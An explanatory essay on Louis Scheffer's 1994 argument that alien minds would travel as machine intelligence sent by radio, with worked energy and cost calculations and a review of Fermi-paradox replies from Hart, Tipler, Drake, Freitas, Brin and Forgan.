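# Louis Scheffer's argument that interstellar travellers would be sent as machine intelligence

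## The argument from the absence of visitors before 1994

Fermi's paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations exist and our failure to find any visitor, colony or signal from them. Our galaxy holds roughly a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so another civilization could have begun hundreds of millions of years before ours. In 1994 the engineer Louis K. Scheffer argued that if a mind can run on a computer, it can travel between stars as data sent by radio, far more cheaply than by ship. Such travellers need a receiver at their destination, and Scheffer inferred that new civilizations would join whoever had already built the receivers instead of colonizing on their own. Each galaxy would then hold at most one advanced civilization, and the absence of visitors would be only weak evidence that we are alone.

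Scheffer was answering the argument from absence, the inference that, since no aliens are here, the galaxy has few or no alien civilizations. Its best-known versions had appeared from 1975 onwards in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, which also published his reply.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

Enrico Fermi did not make this argument, though the paradox is named after him. At a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 he asked some version of "Where is everybody?", but he never published anything on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, quotes letters that Fermi's three surviving lunch companions wrote in 1984. One recalled that they discussed a *New Yorker* cartoon of little green men carrying off the city's trash cans, and then whether flying saucers could travel faster than light. Another, Herbert York, remembered Fermi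 concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. None of the three recalled Fermi doubting that aliens exist. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper that discussed another man's reasoning.

The astronomer Michael Hart began his argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now.

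1. If there were other intelligent species in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it.
2. Colonizing the galaxy takes very little time compared with the galaxy's age, so they would have reached us by now.
3. They are not here.
4. Therefore they do not exist.

Most of the paper defends the first two steps. To estimate the fuel needed, Hart considered a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 0.005 of its mass times the speed of light squared. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.007 of the fuel's mass as energy, and Hart assumed that an engine could turn a third of this into motion. The fuel needed to reach cruising speed then weighs 2.14 times as much as the ship, so ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. Because the ship must also bring its braking fuel up to speed, the factor of 3.14 applies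 twice, and the ship sets out at about ten times its empty mass, which Hart thought modest.

To estimate how long colonization would take, Hart imagined expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, whose colonies later send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If colonists rest between voyages for about as long as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so if aliens are still on their way, the first spacefaring species took nearly all of that time to appear, and we followed within two million years, about one five-thousandth of the galaxy's age. Hart called that a remarkable coincidence. He concluded that we are probably the first civilization in our galaxy, and that a large search for radio messages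 was probably a waste of money.

Gray objects that the argument is a *reductio*, not a paradox. It assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the colonized worlds and that the colonies would last for many millions of years. According to York, Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was feasible.

### Tipler's self-replicating probes

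Hart mostly had crewed ships in mind and mentioned robots in a single sentence. In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler proposed an uncrewed, self-replicating probe, about as intelligent as a human being, that would build copies of itself from local material and send them on to further stars. In a passage that Gray quotes, Tipler wrote that such a machine, with present-day rockets, could explore or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years. In 1981 he extended his conclusion to the whole universe. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence that year.

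A sender using ordinary probes would have to pay for a hundred billion of them to reach a hundred billion stars, but a sender using self-replicating probes pays for only one. That probe flies to a nearby star, mines the asteroids there and builds, say, two copies, each of which does the same at its next stop. After 37 doublings, there are more probes than stars in the galaxy. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) still wrote that the entire galaxy could be reached for "the cost of a single probe".

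The cost of a single probe therefore matters a good deal. The 1980 paper, as quoted on the site Quotewise, puts it below the cost of running a 10-megawatt microwave beacon for several hundred years. Tipler gave a dollar figure in March 1982, when he answered his critics in the letters pages of *Physics Today* under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. He assumed a payload of a thousand tons and a cruising speed of one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, or 30 kilometres a second. The probe would stop in the outskirts of the target system, where he expected every star to have comets and asteroids. If fuel is the main expense and costs as much as gasoline, the probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion, depending on whether it leaves from the outer solar system or from the surface of the Earth.

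The speed in that reply doesn't match the crossing time. At 30 kilometres a second, a probe would take a billion years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a straight line, so crossing in 300 million years would require more than three times that speed. The argument still holds with the longer time, because a billion years is only a tenth of the galaxy's age, but the margin is much smaller than with Hart's ships. The argument also doesn't depend on replicators. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, notes that they make the problem more serious by shortening the time, but that a formidable puzzle would remain if they were impossible.

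### Why one exception is enough

Hart's best argument was against explanations that appeal to what aliens want. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel, that might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants were still there in 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC, or why the civilizations of Procyon, Sirius and Altair never came either. He wrote that such an explanation has to hold for "every race in the Galaxy, and at every time".

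This requirement is now called non-exclusivity. An explanation of the absence must hold for every civilization, since one exception would be enough to bring visitors. The term goes back to the physicist and novelist David Brin. Brin (1983) reviewed the controversy in *The Great Silence* and found that spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the galaxy. A lecturer's summary of that review, *The 'Great Silence'*, gives the principle as an expectation that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković credits Brin but makes the principle a rule for choosing between hypotheses, preferring those that rest on few independent causes. For nuclear war to explain the silence, every civilization must have destroyed itself separately, whereas one gamma-ray burst could halt evolution across a large part of the galaxy.

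One of these claims is about what a population of civilizations is probably like, and the other is about which explanations deserve belief. Brin's version allows that aliens could all behave alike if something made them. The zoo hypothesis, which holds that aliens deliberately leave Earth alone, would need a strong cause of this kind. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) points out that a single message or spacecraft would break the ban on contact. Civilizations that evolved independently would therefore have to police one another.

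### Replies from cost and motive

The radio astronomer Frank Drake thought that Tipler had mistaken the possible for the inevitable. In his letter to Physics Today, he guessed that a replicator, with its mining and manufacturing plant, would weigh at least hundreds of tons. He argued that no society would pay for results 100,000 years away, and that getting results within about a century would require a tenth of light speed. He estimated that this would take some 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. Tipler answered that fusion explosions, not power stations, would drive such a ship. He priced the fast version at $100 trillion, falling to $100 billion in four centuries if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. The fast probe is affordable only if that trend holds. But Drake's energy estimate applies only to fast probes, and a sender willing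 to wait 40,000 years for the first arrival could use a slower one.

Drake (1985) then turned from probes to colonists. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, about seven million times the 6 × 10⁷ joules needed to put it into an orbit as far out as the Moon. Braking at the far end raises the ratio to roughly a hundred million. Sunlight could support some 10²² people in the home system, so a civilization short of room would build there. He allowed that some might launch a few interstellar missions anyway, as people have built pyramids and climbed Everest, but he expected them to stop once they saw the expense, as people stopped building Concordes once the poor economics were plain. This is a good argument against emigration as a cure for overcrowding, but it is much weaker against Tipler's probe, which carries no settlers and whose sender may want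 only knowledge or contact.

John Wolfe of NASA's Ames Research Center argued in *On the Question of Interstellar Travel* (1985) that advanced civilizations forgo interstellar travel because it is very expensive, and perhaps very hazardous, and they can easily transfer information by interstellar communication instead.

Two earlier papers had questioned whether signals are the better way to move information. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, suggested that an advanced society would not keep a thousand powerful transmitters aimed for ages at a thousand stars that might be uninhabited. It would instead send each star a modest probe with a radio, a large store of information and a computer able to converse with anyone it found. The probe would announce itself by repeating our own transmissions back to us, and contact would bring us into a chain of communities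 that already spanned the galaxy.

Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, compared the energy efficiency of signals and probes. He calculated that a radio or light signal can deliver at most log₂(1 + S/N)/h bits per joule-second, where S/N is the ratio of signal to noise and h is Planck's constant. Matter moving at speed v can deliver at most √(1 − v²/c²)/h. At a tenth of light speed the square root is 0.995, so a probe roughly matches a signal that is as strong as the noise. A signal a thousand times stronger than the noise does only ten times better. Freitas estimated the realistic advantage of signals at an order of magnitude or two, which a society that could use the whole output of a star would hardly notice. He still thought radio was the obvious choice for planet-bound societies like ours.

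The near-equality rests on a generous assumption, since the formula for matter treats the ship's entire rest energy as data storage, which no vehicle with an engine comes close to achieving. Freitas's other reasons for preferring probes do not depend on this assumption: a probe can hold a conversation without waiting centuries for each answer, it need not reveal where its makers live, and it may reproduce without using more of their resources. Participants in this exchange all treated signals as messages and travellers as things with mass, a distinction Scheffer later dropped.

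Other critics granted that replicators were affordable but questioned whether anyone sensible would release them. Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote to Physics Today that cosmic rays would corrupt the machines' instructions from one generation to the next, until some competed with their makers for raw materials or came home to attack them. He argued that a society able to plan a thousand years ahead would foresee this and keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs. Tipler later replied that biological descendants are no easier to control than mechanical ones.

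Carl Sagan and William Newman took the argument from the danger of uncontrolled growth furthest, in 1983. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) summarises their view as being that any intelligent race would foresee the problem, abstain from such growth and try to destroy whoever did not. They had argued in 1981 that colonists would spread slowly, as a gas diffuses, and might need about the age of the galaxy to fill it. According to Brin, in *Xenology*, they reached this slow rate by assuming that advanced cultures would hold their populations constant. Benford's society is still prudent only by choice, so it is open to Hart's objection. Destroying those who break the rule is an attempt to provide the enforcing mechanism that Brin's principle requires. But the enforcers would have to catch every replicator before it had copied itself many times, at distances where news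 of a launch may take tens of thousands of years to arrive. A force stationed widely enough to do that would presumably be here too.

Without such a force, the explanation depends on how rare the exceptions are. Michael Gerver, of the Plasma Fusion Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offered a figure in another of the 1982 letters. Given how hard it is to get $30 billion for a project that pays off in twenty years, he could easily believe that the chance of a species spending as much on one that pays off in ten thousand was below one in ten billion. Odds that low would allow a galaxy full of intelligent species and no probes, but Gerver's only evidence for them was the behaviour of one species. Less extreme odds would do little to explain the absence of probes. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that if self-destruction removed only 99 per cent of civilizations, the puzzle would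 be hardly any smaller. Similarly, if expense deterred 99 per cent of the 10,000 civilizations that Hart imagined his opponents defending, a hundred would still be willing to travel, and one of them, with one working replicator, would be enough.

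## The 1994 cost comparison between a radio signal and a ship

The dispute of the 1980s was about whether anyone would pay to send a ship or a probe. Scheffer (1994), in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox*, argued that travellers might need neither. He assumed that machine intelligence is possible, meaning that a mind, either designed by engineers or copied from an organism, can run on a computer. He also assumed that its computers resemble today's "in some very fundamental aspects". If both assumptions hold, a mind can travel as data, and he calculated that sending the data by radio costs many orders of magnitude less than moving matter.

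### What data travel requires

Scheffer's abstract does not name the fundamental aspects, but one can infer what data travel requires. The sender must be able to read out the machine's entire contents and copy them exactly, and different hardware must be able to run the copy. Present-day computers meet these requirements. Their memory is a string of zeros and ones that a program can read without changing it, and any machine that carries out the same instructions will behave the same way. A mind whose abilities depended on the physical quirks of one device, such as trillions of analogue connections that nobody could measure precisely, would have to go by ship even though it was a machine.

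Exact copying matters because radio noise corrupts some of what arrives. A receiver can repair the damage if the message is in zeros and ones. Centauri Dreams' *Is Energy a Key to Interstellar Communication?* (2013) describes a link that gets one bit in a thousand wrong. If the receiver combines five copies of the message, one bit in 100 million is still wrong, and with seven copies, one in 28 billion. Better codes achieve the same accuracy with much less repetition. If the contents are analogue, the receiver can average several noisy copies but can't restore the exact original value.

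Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, similarly assumes that a mind can be separated from the brain or computer it runs on. He adds that the traveller would experience no time during the journey, so a trip to the Andromeda galaxy would feel no longer than one to Mars. The original stays where it was unless someone erases it, so one could equally describe the process as sending a copy.

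Scheffer proposed sending the traveller, a machine intelligence, as a radio signal, with nothing else making the journey. Bracewell and Tipler had already proposed intelligent probes, but the senders would still have had to pay to accelerate the machinery. Scheffer's scheme also differs from the view of Wolfe, who had argued that cheap communication removes the reason to travel. Wolfe had in mind messages that tell their recipients about a distant place, whereas Scheffer's traveller would wake up there and could later transmit itself home.

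Travelling by radio signal requires a receiving station, an antenna with a computer able to run what arrives, to exist already at the destination. Somebody must have physically carried the first stations there, and Scheffer's argument about existing civilizations starts from that fact. A traveller cannot count on strangers to build one. In *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, Freitas (1983) considered a radio message containing instructions for building a computer that would speak for the senders. The recipients would need the skill, materials and tools to build an alien design, and they would have to be brave or foolhardy enough to switch on a device they could not fully understand.

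### The energy needed to send one bit

The idea that interstellar radio is cheap predates 1994. In the 1979 book *Xenology*, Freitas quoted the physicist Edward Purcell as saying that a dollar's worth of electricity could send a ten-word telegram over 12 light-years. But a mind is a much longer message. Hippke multiplies the brain's 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses by an estimated 4.7 bits each and gets 7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Allowing for compression and for larger minds, he considers 10¹² to 10¹⁷ bits plausible. If a telegram is about 500 bits, a mind of 10¹⁶ bits is as long as 20 trillion telegrams and would cost $20 trillion to send at Purcell's price. The case for data travel therefore depends on a cost per bit far below Purcell's.

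Scheffer's analysis counted both the energy of the transmission and the fixed cost of the antennas. The calculation below is an illustration built from standard radio engineering, and its inputs are not Scheffer's. It starts with energy:

E = N · kT ln 2 · λ²d² / (AₜAᵣ)

Here E is the energy the sender must radiate, in joules, and N is the number of bits. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the noise temperature, a measure of how much random radio power the receiver picks up along with the signal. λ is the wavelength, d is the distance, and Aₜ and Aᵣ are the areas of the transmitting and receiving antennas.

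The first of the formula's two parts, kT ln 2, is the least energy per bit that must reach the receiver. A channel with bandwidth B and received power P can carry at most B log₂(1 + P/(kTB)) bits per second. As the bandwidth grows, this rate approaches P/(kT ln 2), so no code can deliver a bit using less energy than kT ln 2. Messerschmitt (2013), in *End-to-end interstellar communication system design for power efficiency*, shows that the same limit holds after allowing for flickering caused by clouds of interstellar gas. With 5 kelvin of noise from a good receiver and 3 from the cosmic background, he gets 7.66 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit.

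The other part accounts for the energy that misses the receiver. At distance d, the beam from a transmitting antenna of area Aₜ has spread over an area of roughly λ²d²/Aₜ. The receiving antenna catches the fraction of the beam that falls on its area Aᵣ. A larger transmitting antenna makes the beam narrower, and a larger receiving antenna catches more of it.

Messerschmitt calculates that a transmitter needs 4,623 watts to send one bit per second over 500 light-years at a wavelength of 6 centimetres. He assumes that the sending and receiving dishes are both the size of the Arecibo telescope, 305 metres across, and 50 per cent efficient. The formula gives the same result.

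### A mind against a million-kilogram ship

Suppose a radio signal with a wavelength of 3 centimetres carries a mind of 10¹⁶ bits over 10 light-years, with a noise temperature of 10 kelvin. Between two perfectly efficient dishes 100 metres across, about one part in 10²³ of the radiated energy arrives, and sending each bit takes 12.5 joules. Sending the whole mind takes 1.25 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 35 billion kilowatt-hours, which is roughly Denmark's annual electricity use.

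For comparison, take a ship of a million kilograms at a tenth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules before any allowance for braking or for losses in the engine. The energy needed for the signal depends on the size of the dishes:

| Diameter of both dishes | Energy per bit | Energy for 10¹⁶ bits over 10 light-years | Ship's kinetic energy divided by signal energy | Distance at which the two are equal |
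|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 12.5 J | 1.25 × 10¹⁷ J | 3,600 | 600 light-years |
| 1 km | 1.25 × 10⁻³ J | 1.25 × 10¹³ J | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 60,000 light-years |
| 10 km | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ J | 1.25 × 10⁹ J | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 6 million light-years |

If both dishes are ten times as wide, each has a hundred times the area, and since the formula includes both areas, the energy needed falls by a factor of 10,000. But sending a signal ten times as far takes a hundred times the energy, whereas a ship that coasts between the stars needs no more fuel for a longer trip. With 100-metre dishes, radio therefore loses its energy advantage at 600 light-years.

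Relay stations would reduce this loss. If ten hops of 10 light-years replace one of 100, each hop costs a hundredth as much as the direct transmission, and all ten together cost a tenth. Hippke makes the same argument about data rate, and expects relays to raise the capacity of an interstellar network by orders of magnitude. An alternative to beaming the information is inscribed matter, in which the sender writes it into an object and ships the object. According to *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), such a probe may arrive whole, while most of a beam of light or radio spreads out and misses its target.

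The table also assumes ideal coding. Messerschmitt estimates that practical designs can come within a factor of ten of the minimum energy if they spread the signal over a wide band. The narrowband signals used as targets in most searches need 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum. A sender who used them with 100-metre dishes would spend more energy than the ship carries.

Scheffer's own result favoured radio much more than the first row of the table does. Later accounts of his paper give the saving as a factor of between 10⁸ and 10¹⁷. The illustrative figures reach that range with a more realistic ship and larger antennas. On Hart's assumptions, a ship that has to brake sets out with nearly nine times its own mass in hydrogen, which releases 5.6 × 10²¹ joules when fused. Radio then takes 10⁸ times less energy with dishes about 700 metres across, and 10¹⁷ times less with dishes about 120 kilometres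 across. The lower end of the range therefore needs antennas not much larger than some already built, while the upper end needs either enormous antennas or a much shorter message.

The ship's speed matters as much as the antennas. Tipler's thousand-ton payload has the same mass as the fast ship in the example, but at 30 kilometres a second its kinetic energy is only 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, a millionth of the fast ship's. A signal sent with 100-metre dishes needs about 280 times as much energy as the payload. With kilometre-wide dishes, the signal needs less energy than the payload, but only by a factor of 36. The payload takes 100,000 years to cover the 10 light-years and the signal takes ten, so the huge energy savings apply to travellers who want to arrive soon.

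Scheffer assumed radio. The λ² in the formula means that shorter wavelengths need less energy, but the formula does not hold for visible light, because a single photon carries far more energy than kT. Large accurate mirrors are also harder to build than large dishes. Using designs from Project Cyclops, an early 1970s study of interstellar communication, Freitas calculated that its microwave system was 9,000 times as efficient as its optical one. In *Transmitting signals over interstellar distances*, Arnold (2013) also found radio more energy-efficient than lasers under his assumptions. Cheaper mirrors could change either ranking, which would strengthen the case for sending data.

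### Adding the cost of the antennas

Scheffer's inclusion of antenna costs matters because, if energy were the only expense, a bigger antenna would always be better. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) applies a similar method to beacons, adding the cost of the antenna, priced per square metre, to the cost of transmitter power, priced per watt. Its prices include $1,000 per square metre and $3 per watt, which can be used to extend the illustration.

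To transmit the 10¹⁶ bits in a year with 100-metre dishes, the sender needs a transmitter that radiates 4 gigawatts and costs about $12 billion, while each dish costs only $8 million. Larger dishes reduce the total cost because, for two equal dishes, the required power falls with the square of their area. The total is lowest when the transmitter costs as much as each dish, about $90 million, which happens with 340-metre dishes and a 30-megawatt transmitter.

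The whole link then costs about $270 million. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to send one traveller adds $26 million, whereas energy equal to the ship's kinetic energy would cost $12.5 trillion. Sending the first traveller, including the cost of the link, therefore costs about one forty-thousandth as much as the ship's energy. Later travellers can use the same antennas and pay only for electricity, which is nearly half a million times cheaper than the ship's energy. These ratios are smaller than those for energy alone with kilometre-wide dishes, but they allow for construction at both ends and leave out the cost of building the ship. In 2005 Scheffer published a paper on a high-power, low-cost transmitter design for deep space.

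Deliberate communication costs little in this calculation because the sender knows where to point and when to stop, and the receiver has a large antenna pointed at the sender. Freitas found that radio and probes cost about the same, but he considered a gigawatt beacon that transmits for a million years to listeners who may not exist. Such a beacon uses about 3 × 10²² joules, enough for 250,000 transmissions of a mind between 100-metre dishes.

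### Why eavesdropping fails

Scheffer concluded that eavesdropping is "probably futile". Under the formula, an economical sender radiates just enough energy for the intended receiver to read each bit, so an eavesdropper who is farther away or outside the beam receives too little to read it.

With a 100-metre dish and a 3-centimetre wavelength, the beam covers about one part in 110 million of the sky. At 10 light-years it is about 190 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so it covers the target's planetary system and little else. A listener outside the beam picks up only stray radiation from the dish, roughly as faint as if the transmitter sent its power equally in all directions. To read the message from the same distance as the intended receiver, an eavesdropper would need 110 million times the receiver's antenna area, or a dish about 1,000 kilometres across.

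If the galaxy held a hundred billion such links pointed in random directions, about 900 of the beams would include the Earth, but most would come from very far away. A signal meant for a station 10 light-years from its sender is nine million times weaker at 30,000 light-years, and reading it there would take a dish 300 kilometres across. Larger transmitting dishes would narrow the beams. If the dishes were a kilometre wide, about nine beams would include the Earth.

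Detecting a signal is easier than decoding it. Live Science's *Finding Them, Finding Us* gives the example of aliens 50 light-years away who point a field of rooftop television antennas at the Earth. A field 15 miles on a side could detect the steady carrier wave of our broadcasts in two minutes. To watch the programmes, the aliens would need a field 150 times as large in each direction, about the size of the United States. But an efficient sender would put little or no energy into a steady carrier, because it conveys no information.

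An efficient signal may also be hard to recognise. Freitas pointed out that a transmission reaches the maximum data rate only when it has no redundancy left, and it then resembles random noise. Hippke, however, writes that an ideal signal looks just like the glow of a warm object only in special cases, and that most natural sources do not match that pattern perfectly anyway. Messerschmitt expects efficient signals to consist of short bursts scattered over time and frequency, which present searches would dismiss as false alarms. He thinks fairly simple changes, including repeated observation of the same spot, could reveal them. Those changes would help a listener inside a beam, who would still need enough antenna area to detect each burst.

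Centauri Dreams' *Finding the Galactic Internet* (2013) describes a network of this kind, proposed by the science writer Timothy Ferris, in which nearly all traffic runs in narrow beams between established planets and automated relays. An outsider would mainly have to hope that the network also kept some antennas broadcasting in all directions to attract newcomers, despite the expense.

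## The 1994 inference from cheap travel to one civilization per galaxy

Cheap data travel does not by itself explain why nobody has come. Hart's opponents had already argued that interstellar travel costs too much, but that explanation failed the test of non-exclusivity, which requires it to hold for every civilization. Scheffer's answer was that fewer civilizations are deciding whether to travel.

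1. Data travel costs far less than physical travel.
2. It works only where a receiving station already exists.
3. A new civilization therefore gains more by joining the civilization that has the stations than by colonizing the galaxy itself.
4. So a galaxy probably has at most one advanced civilization.
5. That civilization may well have unified goals.
6. A single decision not to visit us is then enough to explain why nobody is here.

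Scheffer's abstract contains the claims about cost, joining, one civilization per galaxy and unified goals. The role of the receiving stations is a reconstruction, added because a newcomer would otherwise not need anyone else. The last step is also a reconstruction, based on his remark that unified goals remove "the strongest underpinning" of Fermi's paradox.

There could be "at most one advanced civilization" in a galaxy even if intelligence evolved many times, because a thousand species from a thousand planets could have joined the same civilization. Joining leaves fewer civilizations to decide independently whether to come. If moving bodies is merely expensive, each civilization is less likely to come, but each still decides for itself whether the trip is worth the money, and a rich or obsessive one may go.

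### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 civilizations have arisen in the galaxy and that each has a 1 per cent chance of ever visiting us in a way we would notice. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them visits is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. If they have merged into one civilization that decides once, with the same 1 per cent chance of visiting, the chance of no visit is 99 per cent.

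Nobody knows whether civilizations would merge. Even if the chance that they would is only 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no visitors is still about 10 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which they merged. The absence of visitors is therefore evidence mainly against independent civilizations.

It can still be good evidence that we are alone. The last column of the table shows how confident someone should be that we are alone if they began by thinking it equally likely that the galaxy holds no other civilizations or 1,000 of them.

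| Chance that the civilizations merged | Chance of no visitors if they exist | Confidence that we are alone, given no visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 99% | 50% |

So the absence is weak evidence only for someone who thinks a merger likely. Someone who gives a merger one chance in ten should still raise their confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. That confidence should rise no further, however many civilizations the galaxy is supposed to contain. If a merger were impossible, it would approach certainty as the supposed number grew.

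Complete unity isn't necessary. With three independent groups, the chance of no visitors is 97 per cent, and it takes about 70 groups to lower it to 50 per cent. Time is a bigger difficulty, because Hart wanted an explanation that held at every date as well as for every species. If a unified civilization reconsiders every million years, with a 1 per cent chance of coming each time, it has a 37 per cent chance of staying away for 100 million years. Over a billion years, that chance falls to 4 in 100,000 again, the same as for 1,000 independent civilizations.

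### Where the first stations are

The first civilization had no other civilization to join, so it must have carried its receiving stations to other stars by ship, at full cost. It is fair to ask why we see none of those stations here.

One reply is that the network may not need many stations. Using the earlier illustrative figures for signal energy, sending a mind 1,000 light-years between kilometre-wide dishes takes about as much energy as Denmark's electricity use in a year. If the galactic disc were divided into squares 1,000 light-years on a side, with one station in each, almost every star would be within that range of a station. The galaxy would need about 8,000 stations, or one for every 13 million stars, so it would be no surprise that the Sun doesn't have one.

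A station could also be in the solar system but small. *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes* (2021), a later paper in Hippke's series, describes relays about a metre across and some 1,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which no survey would have noticed by accident. At that distance the Sun's gravity focuses incoming signals and boosts them by a factor of about a billion, so a small relay can pick up signals that would otherwise require an enormous dish.

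The stations might also all be in other parts of the galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, simulated settlers who travel by ship, each time to a suitable system within range. Their first result supports Hart. Even ships as slow as 30 kilometres a second fill the galaxy in about a billion years or less, because the stars themselves drift and carry the settlements with them. But the picture changes once settlements can die. If a settlement lasts for an average time Tₛ, and needs an average time Tₗ to reach another suitable system, the fraction of suitable systems that are occupied settles at

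X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

The chance that a given system has gone unsettled for a time t is then e^(−Xt/Tₗ). For example, if settlements last a million years and take 500,000 years to reproduce, half the suitable systems are occupied at any moment, and any given suitable system has a 37 per cent chance of having had no new settlers in the past million years.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues checked the formula with 117 simulations of 10,000 systems each. In some, settlements died so quickly that the formula predicted an empty galaxy, but clusters of unusually close systems survived by resettling one another, surrounded by large empty regions. In one run with a few clusters of some tens of systems, the chance of going a million years without a settlement was about 89 per cent. The researchers conclude that Hart's Fact A does not show that we are alone, since we may live in one of the gaps. A million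 years is short by Hart's standards, but they add that a brief settlement billions of years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks.

This helps Scheffer's argument less than it seems to, because the gaps exist where settlements keep dying, whereas his civilization has unified goals and lasts for geological ages. In the example above, a lifetime of 100 million years leaves 99.5 per cent of suitable systems occupied. Scheffer's civilization would leave gaps only if it chose to stop building. It might well stop, since a few thousand stations are enough for travellers, but then the explanation depends on what the civilization wants. Hart's objection to such explanations is weaker here, because this one has to hold only for the civilization that owns the stations.

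### Whether a newcomer would join

Data travel saves money only on trips between stations. If there are only 8,000 stations, nearly every star can still be reached only by ship, and a society that wants empty worlds gains little by joining. It could also join and still colonize, since a cheap radio link does not stop anyone from building ships. This is the weakest step in the inference. Having few stations helps to explain why none is here, but it also makes this step weaker.

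The best reply is that a network would offer things that empty worlds can't. In Timothy Ferris's proposed scheme, as Centauri Dreams describes it, each relay is also a library that stores a copy of whatever passes through it. Ferris reasoned that even if civilizations typically communicate for ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age, only one in 1,000 of those that ever lived would still exist. His figure assumes that they arose at a steady rate throughout the galaxy's history. On that assumption, a library that had recorded them all would hold the work of 999 dead civilizations for every living one. A society moved by curiosity would do much better to join than to visit lifeless planets one at a time. This wouldn't be true of a society that wanted land or raw materials, so the hosts would have to require members not to colonize.

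A newcomer would also have to trust its hosts. Whoever owns the computer can read or alter a traveller's memories, switch the traveller off, or run a thousand copies of it. The original can stay at home, so the newcomer risks only a copy, but the copy may suffer, and it knows everything the original knew when it left. A cautious newcomer could ask the hosts to send one of their own members first, to run on the newcomer's hardware. The hosts would then face the same dangers and have a reason to behave well. The newcomer could instead make one physical voyage to put its own station in the hosts' system, but placing its own hardware around other stars would be the start of colonization.

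The chance of no visitors rises even if some civilizations are not reassured. In the worked example, if 930 of the 1,000 civilizations joined, that chance would be about a half, compared with 4 in 100,000 if none joined and 99 per cent if all did.

### Keeping one policy across the galaxy

Light takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a question and its answer can take 200,000. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether a common culture could spread under that limit. Another researcher, T. W. Hair, had calculated that the first civilization might have the galaxy to itself for as long as 300 million years, which would leave plenty of time to set the rules for everyone after it. Forgan added distance to the calculation. For each civilization and the next one to appear, he computed

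H = c²t² − d²

where t is the time between their appearances, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is negative, the later civilization develops radio before any signal from the earlier one can arrive, and so grows up without its influence. In simple models with randomly placed civilizations, H swung back and forth between positive and negative. In more detailed simulations of a sparsely populated galaxy, the chain of influence broke at least once in every one of 30 runs.

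Forgan later counted the resulting groups in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*. When civilizations lasted 100,000 years and nearly all appeared within a few million years of one another, the number of groups levelled off at about three. In the worked example, three groups would explain the absence of visitors almost as well as one. But when civilizations appeared over some hundreds of millions of years, each was its own group until the galaxy held more than 300 of them. With 300 independent civilizations, the chance of no visitors would be only 5 per cent. A single group generally formed only if all civilizations lasted several million years and appeared close together in time.

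Forgan tests whether a newcomer has been under an older culture's influence from the start, which is stricter than Scheffer's argument requires. The newcomer only has to hear about the network before it has colonized very much. Colonists moving at a tenth of the speed of light cover 10,000 light-years in the time a signal takes to cross the whole galaxy. Forgan also allows that groups that begin separately may later agree on a common policy by political means, and cheap travel would give them a motive. The short lifetimes in many of his runs are harder to answer, because a civilization that dies out after 100,000 years has little time to join the network.

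Even a civilization that starts out unified could drift apart. Error correction can help machine intelligence avoid this by keeping the same decision-making program at every station, whereas living things change from generation to generation. Hippke suggests that digital minds in close communication might merge into a single entity, and that a mind could slow its computer's clock to make a journey feel shorter. At a ten-thousandth of normal speed, 100,000 years would feel like ten. But stations thousands of light-years apart are not in close communication, and a civilization running that slowly would be slow to notice a member that had sped up. Identical programs also diverge once they learn from different surroundings.

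Scheffer's civilization might still keep to one policy even if some members disagree. A traveller who arrives as data has only the ships and factories that the station's owners provide, so the owners can enforce a policy the traveller dislikes. They don't have this control over members who stayed at home and kept their own factories.

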